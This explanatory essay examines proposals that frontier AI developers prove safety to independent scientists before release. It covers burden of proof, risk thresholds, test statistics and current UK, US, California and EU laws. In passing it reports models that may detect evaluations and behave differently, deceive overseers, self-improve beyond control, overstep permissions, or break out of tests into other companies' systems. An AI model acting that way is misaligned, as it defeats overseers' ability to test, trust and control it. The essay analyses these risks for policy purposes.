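# Requiring independent safety demonstrations for AI systems, and what would make the requirement credible

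## What is being demanded, and of whom

A mandatory safety demonstration is a proposed rule that would require a company building a powerful AI system to show that the system is safe before training it further or releasing it. Scientists outside the company would have to accept the evidence. The proposal mostly targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Its supporters include some of the researchers whose work made those models possible. Some critics want outsiders to check the companies but not to have a veto, and others want no mandate at all.

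Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, described the demand in a May 2026 interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. He said that if researchers could demonstrate AI systems that were competitive, capable and safe, governments would find it easier to make developers show that their systems are safe "in a way that independent scientists will say yes". He added that many governments now focus on economic competition, and that this blinds them to the risks.

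Bengio makes three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others. He implies, without quite saying, that governments should require a safety demonstration that independent scientists accept. He predicts that this requirement would be easier to impose if there were a proof of feasibility, meaning a working example of a system both capable and safe enough to meet it. He also argues that governments have not acted because they are watching the economic race.

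The prediction depends heavily on why governments hold back. A safe and competitive system would address the fear that safety would make them lose the race, but it may not address other reasons. Bengio mentions some of these in the same interview, including that officials picture future AI as a slightly better version of today's and that people discount dangers they cannot directly see. He also has a stake in the prediction, since he leads LawZero, a nonprofit that hopes to provide the proof with a design named Scientist AI.

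By September 2026 he had grown more hopeful because of public opinion rather than any proof of feasibility. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ afirma que esta tecnología está llegando a un punto de inflexión* (2026) reports that he saw opinion moving after a run of security incidents and expected governments to follow, as they did early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The same article reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he does not want the United States to lose its lead over China, which closely fits the diagnosis.

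Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, makes a similar demand. According to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he said in October 2026 that AI companies should have to convince a federal regulator before release, as drugmakers must convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The following month he asked more specifically for "very good statistical evidence", given to an independent authority, that a model "does more good than harm", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

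A harmless but useless model would pass Bengio's test and fail Hinton's. A model that sped up medical research but carried a small chance of disaster might fail Bengio's and pass Hinton's, depending on how the authority weighed the benefit against the risk.

In October 2026 both men also joined about 400 scientists in signing a milder open letter (The News International, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight body*). It calls for an international body that would set standards for containment (keeping a system under test away from outside networks) and keep a register of serious incidents. The signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient and want independent oversight, but such a body could do its work without having to approve releases. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign, and blames the recent incidents on engineering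 failures.

Nearly everyone who calls for independent safety demonstrations would require them of only a few companies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that only a handful of companies develop such models, and argues that they should do the work because they have more information than a regulator, have it earlier, and would find some of it hard to hand over even when the law requires it. One common way to decide who is covered is by the amount of computation used in training, which is a crude proxy for danger. The rule would then apply to a company planning a training run above some large threshold, but not to a start-up adapting a small model.

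### Five requirements, from weakest to strongest

The mildest requirement is that a company publish a safety plan setting out which dangers it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can then hold the company to the plan, but they still do not know whether the plan is any good or whether the company will follow it, and the plan may not specify how much risk is too much. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guide to AI risk has this last gap. Under the guide, companies should stop development where catastrophic risks are present, but it sets no level of acceptable risk (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, *Affirmative safety*, 2024), so each company judges for itself whether it should stop.

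A law can go further and make the company test its model. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find holes in a bank's software or whether it deceives its users when that gives it an advantage. A company that runs its own evaluations chooses the tests and judges the results, so this requirement leaves open whether the tests look for the right thing and what counts as failing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, recounts how an American drug firm's laboratory tested a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance in 1937 and cleared it. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

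In an outside audit, an auditor independent of the developer checks the developer's claims, systems or conduct against a stated standard. Testing the model itself falls to an independent evaluator, a person or body that tests or audits AI systems and does not belong to the developer. Much depends on the standard, since a company that has claimed very little can pass an honest audit of its claims. An audit also does not determine what happens after a bad report. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gathered public comments on these questions, and its *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) cites one warning that audits before release may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings.

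In a safety demonstration, the developer must present evidence and argument that the system's risks are below a stated level, and people outside the company judge whether it has shown this. Wasil and colleagues use the term "affirmative safety" for the principle that the developer must produce positive evidence of safety, and that a lack of evidence of danger is not enough. They illustrate this with Richard Feynman's reflections on the Challenger space shuttle. Parts of the equipment had been eroding in ways the design did not predict. The shuttle had survived this before, but Feynman argued that survival guaranteed nothing while the cause remained poorly understood.

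A safety demonstration usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case for a car on paved roads does not cover the same car on rough ground, and a general-purpose AI model has no single setting. For AI, Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence from a model's outputs, its internal workings and the way the company trained it. They would also look at how the company is run, including whether it could stop someone from stealing a copy of the model.

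"Below a stated level" needs a number, or at least a ranking. A risk threshold is a level of probability and severity of harm above which a system may not proceed. Wasil and colleagues propose that the regulator set the thresholds, and they offer illustrative figures: 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They do not say whether the figures apply per model or per year, which makes a large difference. If ten companies each released five models a year, each model exactly at a limit of 1 in 100,000, the combined yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,000. Nuclear regulators avoid this ambiguity by requiring reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

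If a demonstration fails to persuade the outside scientists but the law gives them no power to stop anything, the company may publish their objections and go ahead. A prior approval rule prevents this by barring the developer from releasing a system, or in stricter versions training it, until a public authority has agreed. New medicines are the familiar example. A drugmaker tests a compound and submits its findings, and, as Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* summarises the rule, it generally has to give evidence of both safety and effectiveness before it can sell. *Certified Safe* sketches an AI version modelled on aircraft certification. The regulator first authorises training. During training, the regulator lists requirements and the company plans an experiment to meet each one. The company runs the experiments after training, and the regulator permits deployment only if the results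 satisfy the requirements.

Even a requirement this strong leaves open at what stage a company must demonstrate safety. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that requiring a licence only for release may come too late, because thieves can steal a model before then and because companies already use models internally and try them out on small groups. Bengio's strongest plea in the 80,000 Hours interview is for companies not to let an AI system they cannot trust design the next one. That work happens inside the company, so a requirement that applied only at release would not cover it.

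### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

Requiring approval also leaves open what the authority does when the evidence in the file is inconclusive. The burden of proof determines who loses in that case, the developer who wants to proceed or the regulator who wants to stop it.

In a hypothetical case, a regulator decides that a new model may give usable help with designing a pathogen in at most 1 of every 1,000 determined attempts. Independent evaluators make 300 attempts, and the model refuses every time. This is only weak evidence that the model meets the limit. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^300. A model exactly at the limit would show no failures about 74% of the time, and a model at five times the limit would do so about 22% of the time. The evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true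 rate is below about 1%, which is ten times the limit.

For the same model and test results, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator has to show that the model exceeds the limit, it has no failure to cite, and the developer releases the model. If the developer has to show that the model stays within the limit, 300 attempts are too few to do so, and the regulator refuses.

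A developer who bears the burden of proof can run more tests. About 3,000 clean attempts would meet this limit, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. These limits are for the rate of bad answers, and the probability of an actual catastrophe is much harder to estimate. The calculations also assume that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. Bengio thinks the most advanced systems can recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and change their behaviour to pass. If a model has this ability, another thousand clean runs may provide no further evidence of safety.

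Assigning the burden of proof also requires a rule for how much proof is enough, and people who broadly agree can still disagree widely on this. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that as AI approaches superintelligence, a level well beyond human ability, he wants something like 99.999% assurance. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, who shares most of his worries, thought 99% might be enough, since AI could also help reduce other dangers. Bengio replied that his figure covered only deceptive behaviour by the AI. Taken at face value, Wiblin's figure allows a chance of failure a thousand times higher than Bengio's.

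A regulator can mistakenly approve a dangerous system or refuse a safe one. Moving the burden of proof makes one of these mistakes rarer but the other more common, and only better evidence reduces both.

When a regulator approves a dangerous AI system, many of the people it harms may never have dealt with the developer. A court can later make the developer compensate them for some of the harm. According to Tom's Guide, Hinton objects to relying on this, citing thalidomide, the 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as proof that releasing first and suing later is the wrong order.

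When a regulator refuses a safe system, the developer loses income and time. The people the system would have helped also lose out, but they are hard to count because nobody can say who would have benefited. Smaller companies may be hurt more than large ones. Several commenters warned NTIA that compulsory licensing would protect established firms from newcomers. One added that waiting for permission could delay the repair of faults in products already on the market, which would leave people using the faulty versions for longer.

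Wrongly approving a model can also be harder to undo than wrongly refusing one. A regulator that wrongly refuses a model can reconsider when the company returns with 3,000 test runs, though the delay may be serious. A regulator that wrongly approves one can order the company to switch it off if the model runs only on computers the company controls. But if the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its trained parameters, anyone can run or alter it, and no one can recall the copies people have already made.

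## The case for requiring a safety demonstration before release

In December 2023, Yoshua Bengio argued to US senators that a potentially dangerous AI system should be considered "unsafe until proven safe", as a new drug is (Bengio, 2023, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). He was speaking at a forum on AI risk convened by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. He said developers should have to produce scientific evidence of safety both before fully training such a system and before releasing it. Because he did not expect that evidence ever to guarantee safety, he also wanted regulators to have an off-switch for the most advanced systems.

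Bengio's main argument was about incentives. When the government has to find the fault, a company loses nothing if the government's testers are slow or look in the wrong place, because it can release the system if they find nothing. When the company has to show that its system is safe, uncertainty about safety keeps the system off the market, so the company has a reason to pay for research that would reduce that uncertainty. He expected this to make companies invest far more in safety research.

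### Why outside testers cannot carry the burden

Outside testers know less about a model than the company that built it, and depend on that company for access. A committee of British MPs heard in 2026 that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

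A clean report from such testers may establish little. Suppose 10 of every 100 new frontier models have a catastrophic flaw, and testers catch the flaw 60% of the time. Six flawed models fail, and the other 94 models get a clean report. Four of those 94, or about 1 in 24, are flawed. Testing has usefully cut the risk by more than half, but the remaining risk is still high. To reduce it to 1 in 100,000, the testers would have to miss no more than about 1 in 11,000 flawed models.

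A developer can change the model, whereas testers can only inspect the one they are given. If there is too little evidence about one design, the developer can build a simpler or less autonomous system for which it can provide more evidence.

The developer also gains most from release. Companies told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but according to the Society for Computers & Law's account, they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Former employees described commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. Some of these witnesses had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, so they are not a random sample of staff (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). But the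 incentive they describe exists even if most of their colleagues do not share their worries.

In *Taking control*, a set of proposals originally aimed at the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) makes a similar criticism of responsible scaling policies. These are voluntary policies under which a company tests its own models for dangerous capabilities to decide what precautions they need. Development continues until a test finds a danger, so in effect the auditor has to prove that a model is dangerous. Miotti argues that this would be safe only if testers had a complete list of dangerous capabilities and a reliable test for each one, and that they have neither.

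Some mistakes cannot be corrected afterwards. Bengio told the senators that a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, should decide whether a powerful model may become open-weight, because no government could keep track of the copies once the weights were released. Loss of control is the other main case. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, warned the Prime Minister about AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. It wrote that signs of this might appear only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by Politico. If that is right, a regulator that waits for evidence of danger will act too late to prevent it.

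Developers can stop many AI harms from continuing after release. If a model running on a company's own computers gives bad medical advice, the company can withdraw or correct it, though it cannot undo harm already done. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to demand proof in advance for open-weight release and for systems that might escape control, but a much weaker reason to demand it for everything a frontier model does.

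### What a developer would have to show

A developer would first need to know which limits it had to meet. Wasil and colleagues suggest example thresholds for eight categories of risk. They give the same limit to widespread loss of control, which they define as potentially leading to human extinction, and to AI-enabled hacking that causes a major national security risk. A regulator who weighed probability against the size of the harm would surely set very different limits for the two. These thresholds are only examples, but they show that setting one can involve a lot of judgement that the final limit doesn't reveal.

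Wasil and colleagues suggest gathering evidence from a model's behaviour with an experiment called sandwiching. A novice gives a model feedback while it trains on a task, and an expert then checks whether the model learned to do the task correctly or only to give answers that a novice would mistake for correct. The novice stands in for all of humanity once models know more than any expert. A training method that produces plausible falsehoods under the novice's feedback would be a poor choice for supervising such models.

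One model might follow instructions, while another follows them only when it infers that someone is watching. If the two behave identically during testing, their outputs cannot be used to tell them apart. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose testing the developer's methods for detecting deception as well as its model. An examiner might give the developer 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and restrict the test to cases where honest and deceptive models give the same outputs. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings. A developer that could do this repeatedly, in varied settings, would have good evidence for a claim that its own model is honest. In 2024, however, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from this kind of research that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

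Miotti calls his version "gating critical experiments". Before building a critical system, a company would have to show that the system is safe by criteria that government inspectors could verify. His examples include a convincing case that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and evidence that bypassing its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. For comparison, Bengio told the senators that removing the protections on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, cost only a few hundred dollars.

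However, companies would need a licence only for a middle band of models. Below a "danger threshold" of computing power, they could carry on as usual. Above a higher threshold, only a single multinational consortium could train models. Miotti would initially set this upper limit at 10^24 computing operations, which he describes as roughly the size of ChatGPT in 2023. The frontier models of 2026 are well above that, so unless the consortium raised the limit, no amount of evidence would get a company's frontier model approved.

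Both proposals depend on someone setting thresholds. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) explain that this is hard because risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to span a very broad range, with no clear place to draw a line. They recommend adding margins of safety, accepting thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and judging a model against a base case, by how much more harm someone could do with it than without it. They also recommend affirmative safety as a way to get companies to comply.

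Nuclear regulators already use such a comparison. Wasil and colleagues explain that the American limit on deaths from reactor accidents is 0.1% of certain other risks the population already faces. Miotti presents a related limit, on cancer, as a 0.1% chance that a reactor raises nearby residents' cancer risk, which is a different quantity. A comparative threshold may suit AI better than an absolute one because researchers can test part of it directly. They can give one group the model and another only ordinary sources, then compare how far each gets with a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

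The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025 that both Bengio and Hinton signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. A company can submit a file and get an answer under a prior approval rule, but it could not lift this ban by its own efforts, because the evidence has to persuade a scientific community that disagrees sharply about AI risk and has no procedure for declaring a consensus. The public could also refuse a system that every scientist thought safe. The Statement is stricter than Bengio's demand in these respects, but narrower because it covers only superintelligence.

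### Three proposals from November 2026

Legislators and officials brought parts of this case into concrete proposals in November 2026, after a run of security incidents.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". The AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it sees a model before release, or that anyone acts when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, and a bill in the next parliamentary session.

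As the Society for Computers & Law describes the plan, ministers would decide what risks the country should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The regulator could delay or prohibit deployment and pause high-risk training.

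Under the committee's plan, ministers would set the acceptable level of risk, so a company could not pass by making only a weak safety claim. But the committee acknowledges that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep these models off the British market but could seldom stop anyone from training them.

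The government had two months to answer an earlier parliamentary report on AI (Rijo 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). On the same timetable, it would answer this one in mid-January 2027. Meanwhile, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed four international guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing their risks (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Those checks could happen after release, so Burnham is asking for less than the committee is.

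California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations from a group of experts on the same day as the British report. Under the recommendations, according to the California newspaper Random Lengths News, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

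That last power directly addresses Bengio's worry about companies letting an untrustworthy AI design the next one. Verification at every stage also suggests that a company must satisfy a verifier before moving on. But Newsom's announcement leaves open who would bear the burden of proof, because it does not specify which models the rules would cover, how long verification could take, or whether a company could proceed if the verifier could not reach a conclusion.

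The American AI Security Act is more specific. Gottheimer announced it in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York. It would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations.

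An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June also allows the government up to 30 days of access before release, but only if companies volunteer, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Act would make the review compulsory, but MeriTalk reports that a developer could deploy its model if the government did not finish the review in time.

This default largely reverses the burden of proof. The hypothetical model discussed earlier refused all 300 dangerous requests, about a tenth of the number needed to show that it met its limit. If the NSA has made only those 300 attempts when the sixty days run out, the developer may release the model, whereas Bengio's rule would block its release on the same evidence. The Act mainly requires the developer to provide access and information, and the developer can release the model without persuading anyone that it is safe.

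The NSA could often run out of time to finish a review. If five companies each submitted six versions a year and every review took the full sixty days, the agency would have about five reviews under way at any moment, each of a system its reviewers had not seen before. Much would depend on when the sixty days start. If they start when the company submits the model, rather than when the file is complete, a company that answers questions slowly makes it more likely that time will run out before the review is finished.

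The deadline is meant to stop an understaffed or hostile agency from keeping a safe model off the market for years by never deciding. Gottheimer has said that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", as quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, and permission by default helps him make that claim. But a law could instead keep the model unreleased and make the agency publish its reasons for a delay, or let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

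*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. If the government has to establish that a model is unsafe before blocking it, this draft too would allow release when the evidence is inconclusive. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including any that California adopts.

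In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory testing before release. A company can support mandatory testing and still oppose requiring a safety demonstration, because a testing requirement does not settle what happens when the results are inconclusive.

### Whether the requirement is a ban under another name

The main objection to mandatory safety demonstrations is that a rule prohibits a product if no one can produce the evidence the rule requires. Some supporters of these demonstrations have made statements that support this objection. Miotti writes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". AISI's letter to the Prime Minister states that there is no reliable evidence that existing methods are sufficient to oversee and control substantially more powerful systems.

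Moving the burden of proof does not improve the tests, and a developer who relied on testing alone would need the same accuracy as the outside testers.

The difficulty is worse for a demonstration before training. Bengio told the senators that we often do not know the properties of advanced AI systems until someone builds them. He would use the amount of computing power to identify designs that may be unsafe, but this measure cannot show that a design is safe. His phrase "full training" may allow a company to train a model partway, test it, and apply for permission to continue, although the later stages might produce abilities that the earlier tests could not reveal.

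An impossible standard might not even work as a ban. If several large companies all fail to meet it, the regulator will come under pressure to accept whatever evidence they have. The safety demonstration could then become a formality, and the public would have an official assurance of safety based on little evidence. Legislators who want to stop frontier development would do better to vote for that openly than to rely on a licensing body to refuse every application.

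One reply is to make the requirement stricter for more capable systems. Bengio asked for a demonstration only from developers of systems capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous, and the British committee refers to designated high-risk systems. A company with a less capable model could meet a lighter requirement, perhaps by showing that the model can't help with a biological weapon. This answers the objection for most AI development but not for frontier models, which are the most likely to need a full demonstration and the hardest to provide one for. The capability thresholds would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computing power.

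Supporters can also ask for narrower claims. A company might make a safety case only for answering customers' questions on its own servers, with safeguards in place and staff able to shut the model down. AISI's warning is about substantially more powerful systems, so existing methods may be enough for some present ones. The committee's proposal to reassess a system when its capabilities, safeguards or use change would stop a company from using a narrow approval to cover something new.

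This seems the most practical reply for models that stay under a company's control. It helps much less with open-weight models, since anyone can remove the safeguards and use the model outside the setting that the safety case assumed. It also requires regulators to state exactly what they have approved. A company might be able to show that a model is safe enough to answer customers' questions for the next six months, but customers and politicians may well take this to mean that the model is safe in general.

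Others accept that they are asking for a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. ControlAI, the British campaign group to which Miotti belongs, has drafted a model law for the UK, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. The Statement on Superintelligence also calls for a ban, but it names the conditions for ending it.

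People who hold this view would keep the requirement even if every developer failed it. They think nobody should build a superintelligent system if nobody can show that it would stay under control, and they see the lack of evidence as the reason for the rule. Bengio takes a similar position. He told the senators that "uncontrollable AI must never be built", and he would let development proceed only as researchers learned to show that a system was controllable.

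An open ban avoids the charge of being a ban in disguise, but it weakens Bengio's argument about incentives. A company will spend heavily to meet a safety requirement if it thinks it can succeed and then sell the product. If the requirement looks unreachable for decades, the company may get a better return from lobbying against the law or moving its work to another country. The incentive argument therefore depends on a standard that is demanding but attainable, and nobody has yet shown that such a standard exists for frontier models. A proof of feasibility like the one Bengio hopes to provide would matter whatever its effect on governments, because it would give companies reason to think that spending on safety could get a model approved.

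## The case for outside checks without prior approval

Even if nobody can yet say what evidence would show that a frontier model is safe, a legislature can make companies disclose what they know, let outsiders inspect them, and report what goes wrong. Many people who prefer this approach share Bengio's worries. But while he would keep a model off the market when the evidence for its safety is poor, they would let the company release it under observation and have the government stop it if a clear danger appeared.

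Prior approval needs a pass mark, and supporters of outside checks think the science is not yet good enough to set one. A regulator that set the mark today would have to rely on tests that may not measure the danger. A badly chosen mark could last for years, because companies and agencies organise their work around a rule once it is law.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. They may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The report favours laws that produce evidence first and guide stricter policy later. Companies would design their own precautions, since they hold much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies would then check the companies' claims. The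 approach takes its name from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned after its governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill.

Watching a model in use can also reveal failures that are too rare to show up in tests. Suppose an AI agent oversteps its permissions in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. Testers who watch it do 300 tasks have about a 0.3% chance of seeing this happen. If customers then give it 10 million tasks a month, it will overstep about 100 times a month, and a company that notices only a tenth of these cases will still learn of about ten. Monitoring does not help, however, when the first instance of a failure is a catastrophe.

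Supporters can also point to incidents in 2026, when AI agents attacked business and government websites while companies were testing the agents' hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A rule that applied only at release would have come too late, but inspectors with continuing access to a company might have noticed that its test environments were insecure. This argument doesn't count against Bengio's version of the demand, which also applies before full training.

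Outside checks leave the burden of proof with the government, so a model goes on sale when the evidence is inconclusive. Supporters can accept this if they expect some warning of most dangers while there is still time to act. That expectation is least plausible for open-weight models and for systems that might escape control.

### What the laws and bills require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the model for most American proposals. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and address catastrophic risks. As National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, they must also publish a report before deploying each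 new model, and every three months send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What they must show, and to whom | What follows from failure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Framework and model reports to the public; risk summaries and serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
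| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors | Qualifications, methods and independence, to a state agency | An unregistered auditor may not sell audits of compliance with state law | Signed on 9 September 2026; registration not yet compulsory |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers above the same computing and revenue limits as SB 53 | A more detailed framework to the public; incidents within 72 hours to the state | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
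| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties generally above 10^25 operations | Model tests, risk assessments and serious incidents, to the European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Framework and annual audit; for the largest, continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | Up to $1 million per violation per day; temporary stop orders | Introduced in July 2026; one of its two authors is rewriting it |

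None of these makes a company wait for permission. New York came closest with the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, which prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor and legislators removed that clause in negotiations and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

In 2026 Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies this requirement as the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. California has started by regulating auditors, without yet requiring companies to hire them. SB 813 sets up a voluntary government credential for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 requires all auditors of compliance with state AI law to register. An auditor may not check its own earlier work, or assign anyone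 who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past year. Commissioning an audit may reduce a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registration was to become compulsory in 2029, but in September the governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state to bring some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

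The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above a tenth of that computing power, and requires its provider to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable earlier one, or if they searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but companies may find it easiest to use for the newest risks, which the fewest people are qualified to evaluate.

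The Code also requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk and to go ahead only if the model meets them. This is nearly a safety demonstration, except that the company sets the criteria and decides whether its model has passed. The company sends its report to the AI Office but does not wait for an answer.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most developed federal bill of this kind. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer would also need a framework and an annual audit of whether it follows that framework. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at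 least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The higher tiers apply only to companies that meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A company could raise $20 billion from investors, train a frontier model and use it only for its own research, with almost no sales. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would not need a framework, audit or verifier. This is close to the case that worries Bengio most, in which an AI system that nobody outside the company has checked helps to build the next one. SB 53's revenue threshold creates a similar gap.

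The penalties also differ in size relative to a company's revenue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to SB 53's main duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that broke one rule every day for a year could owe $365 million, or about 7% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 had been in force for only ten months when the Carnegie report appeared in November 2026. Singer and colleagues call it a "critical first step" and credit it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. They also find that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to AI systems that automate AI research. The state still has basic choices to make as it implements the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed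 a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

The report defends the law on the grounds that it should generate evidence for later rules. This defence does not show that the law has made any model safer. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One now works at Anthropic, one at the California emergency office that receives reports under the law, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. These moves do not make the findings wrong, and the report openly criticises the law's gaps.

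The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, exposed one of those gaps. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. An AI agent that broke out of a test and into another company's computers without hurting anyone would not meet that part of the definition. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), Newsom's September order asked experts how to extend the definition to "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack".

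The argument that disclosure produces evidence depends heavily on whether the law requires reports of incidents that cause no harm. The hypothetical agent that oversteps its permissions 100 times a month would give plenty of warning before anyone was hurt, but regulators would learn little if the law required a report only after an injury. The FRONTIER Act lists any loss of control as a critical safety incident, whether or not it does harm. It also lists cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

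### Who writes the standard

A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it exactly. The law requires the company to state its risk thresholds but does not set them. An audit of whether the company followed its framework doesn't solve the problem of a weak framework.

Twenty organisations made this objection in a September 2026 letter to US senators, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and more internal and external examination of models before deployment. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, was one of the individual signatories. The letter does not specify what the standards should contain or whether a company would have to wait for approval,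 so it could be read as supporting either Bengio's proposal or a stricter form of outside checks.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), an early review of SB 53, had already raised the same doubt about disclosure. It scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. The scores depend on the analyst's choice of principles, but they show how much the law leaves to the companies.

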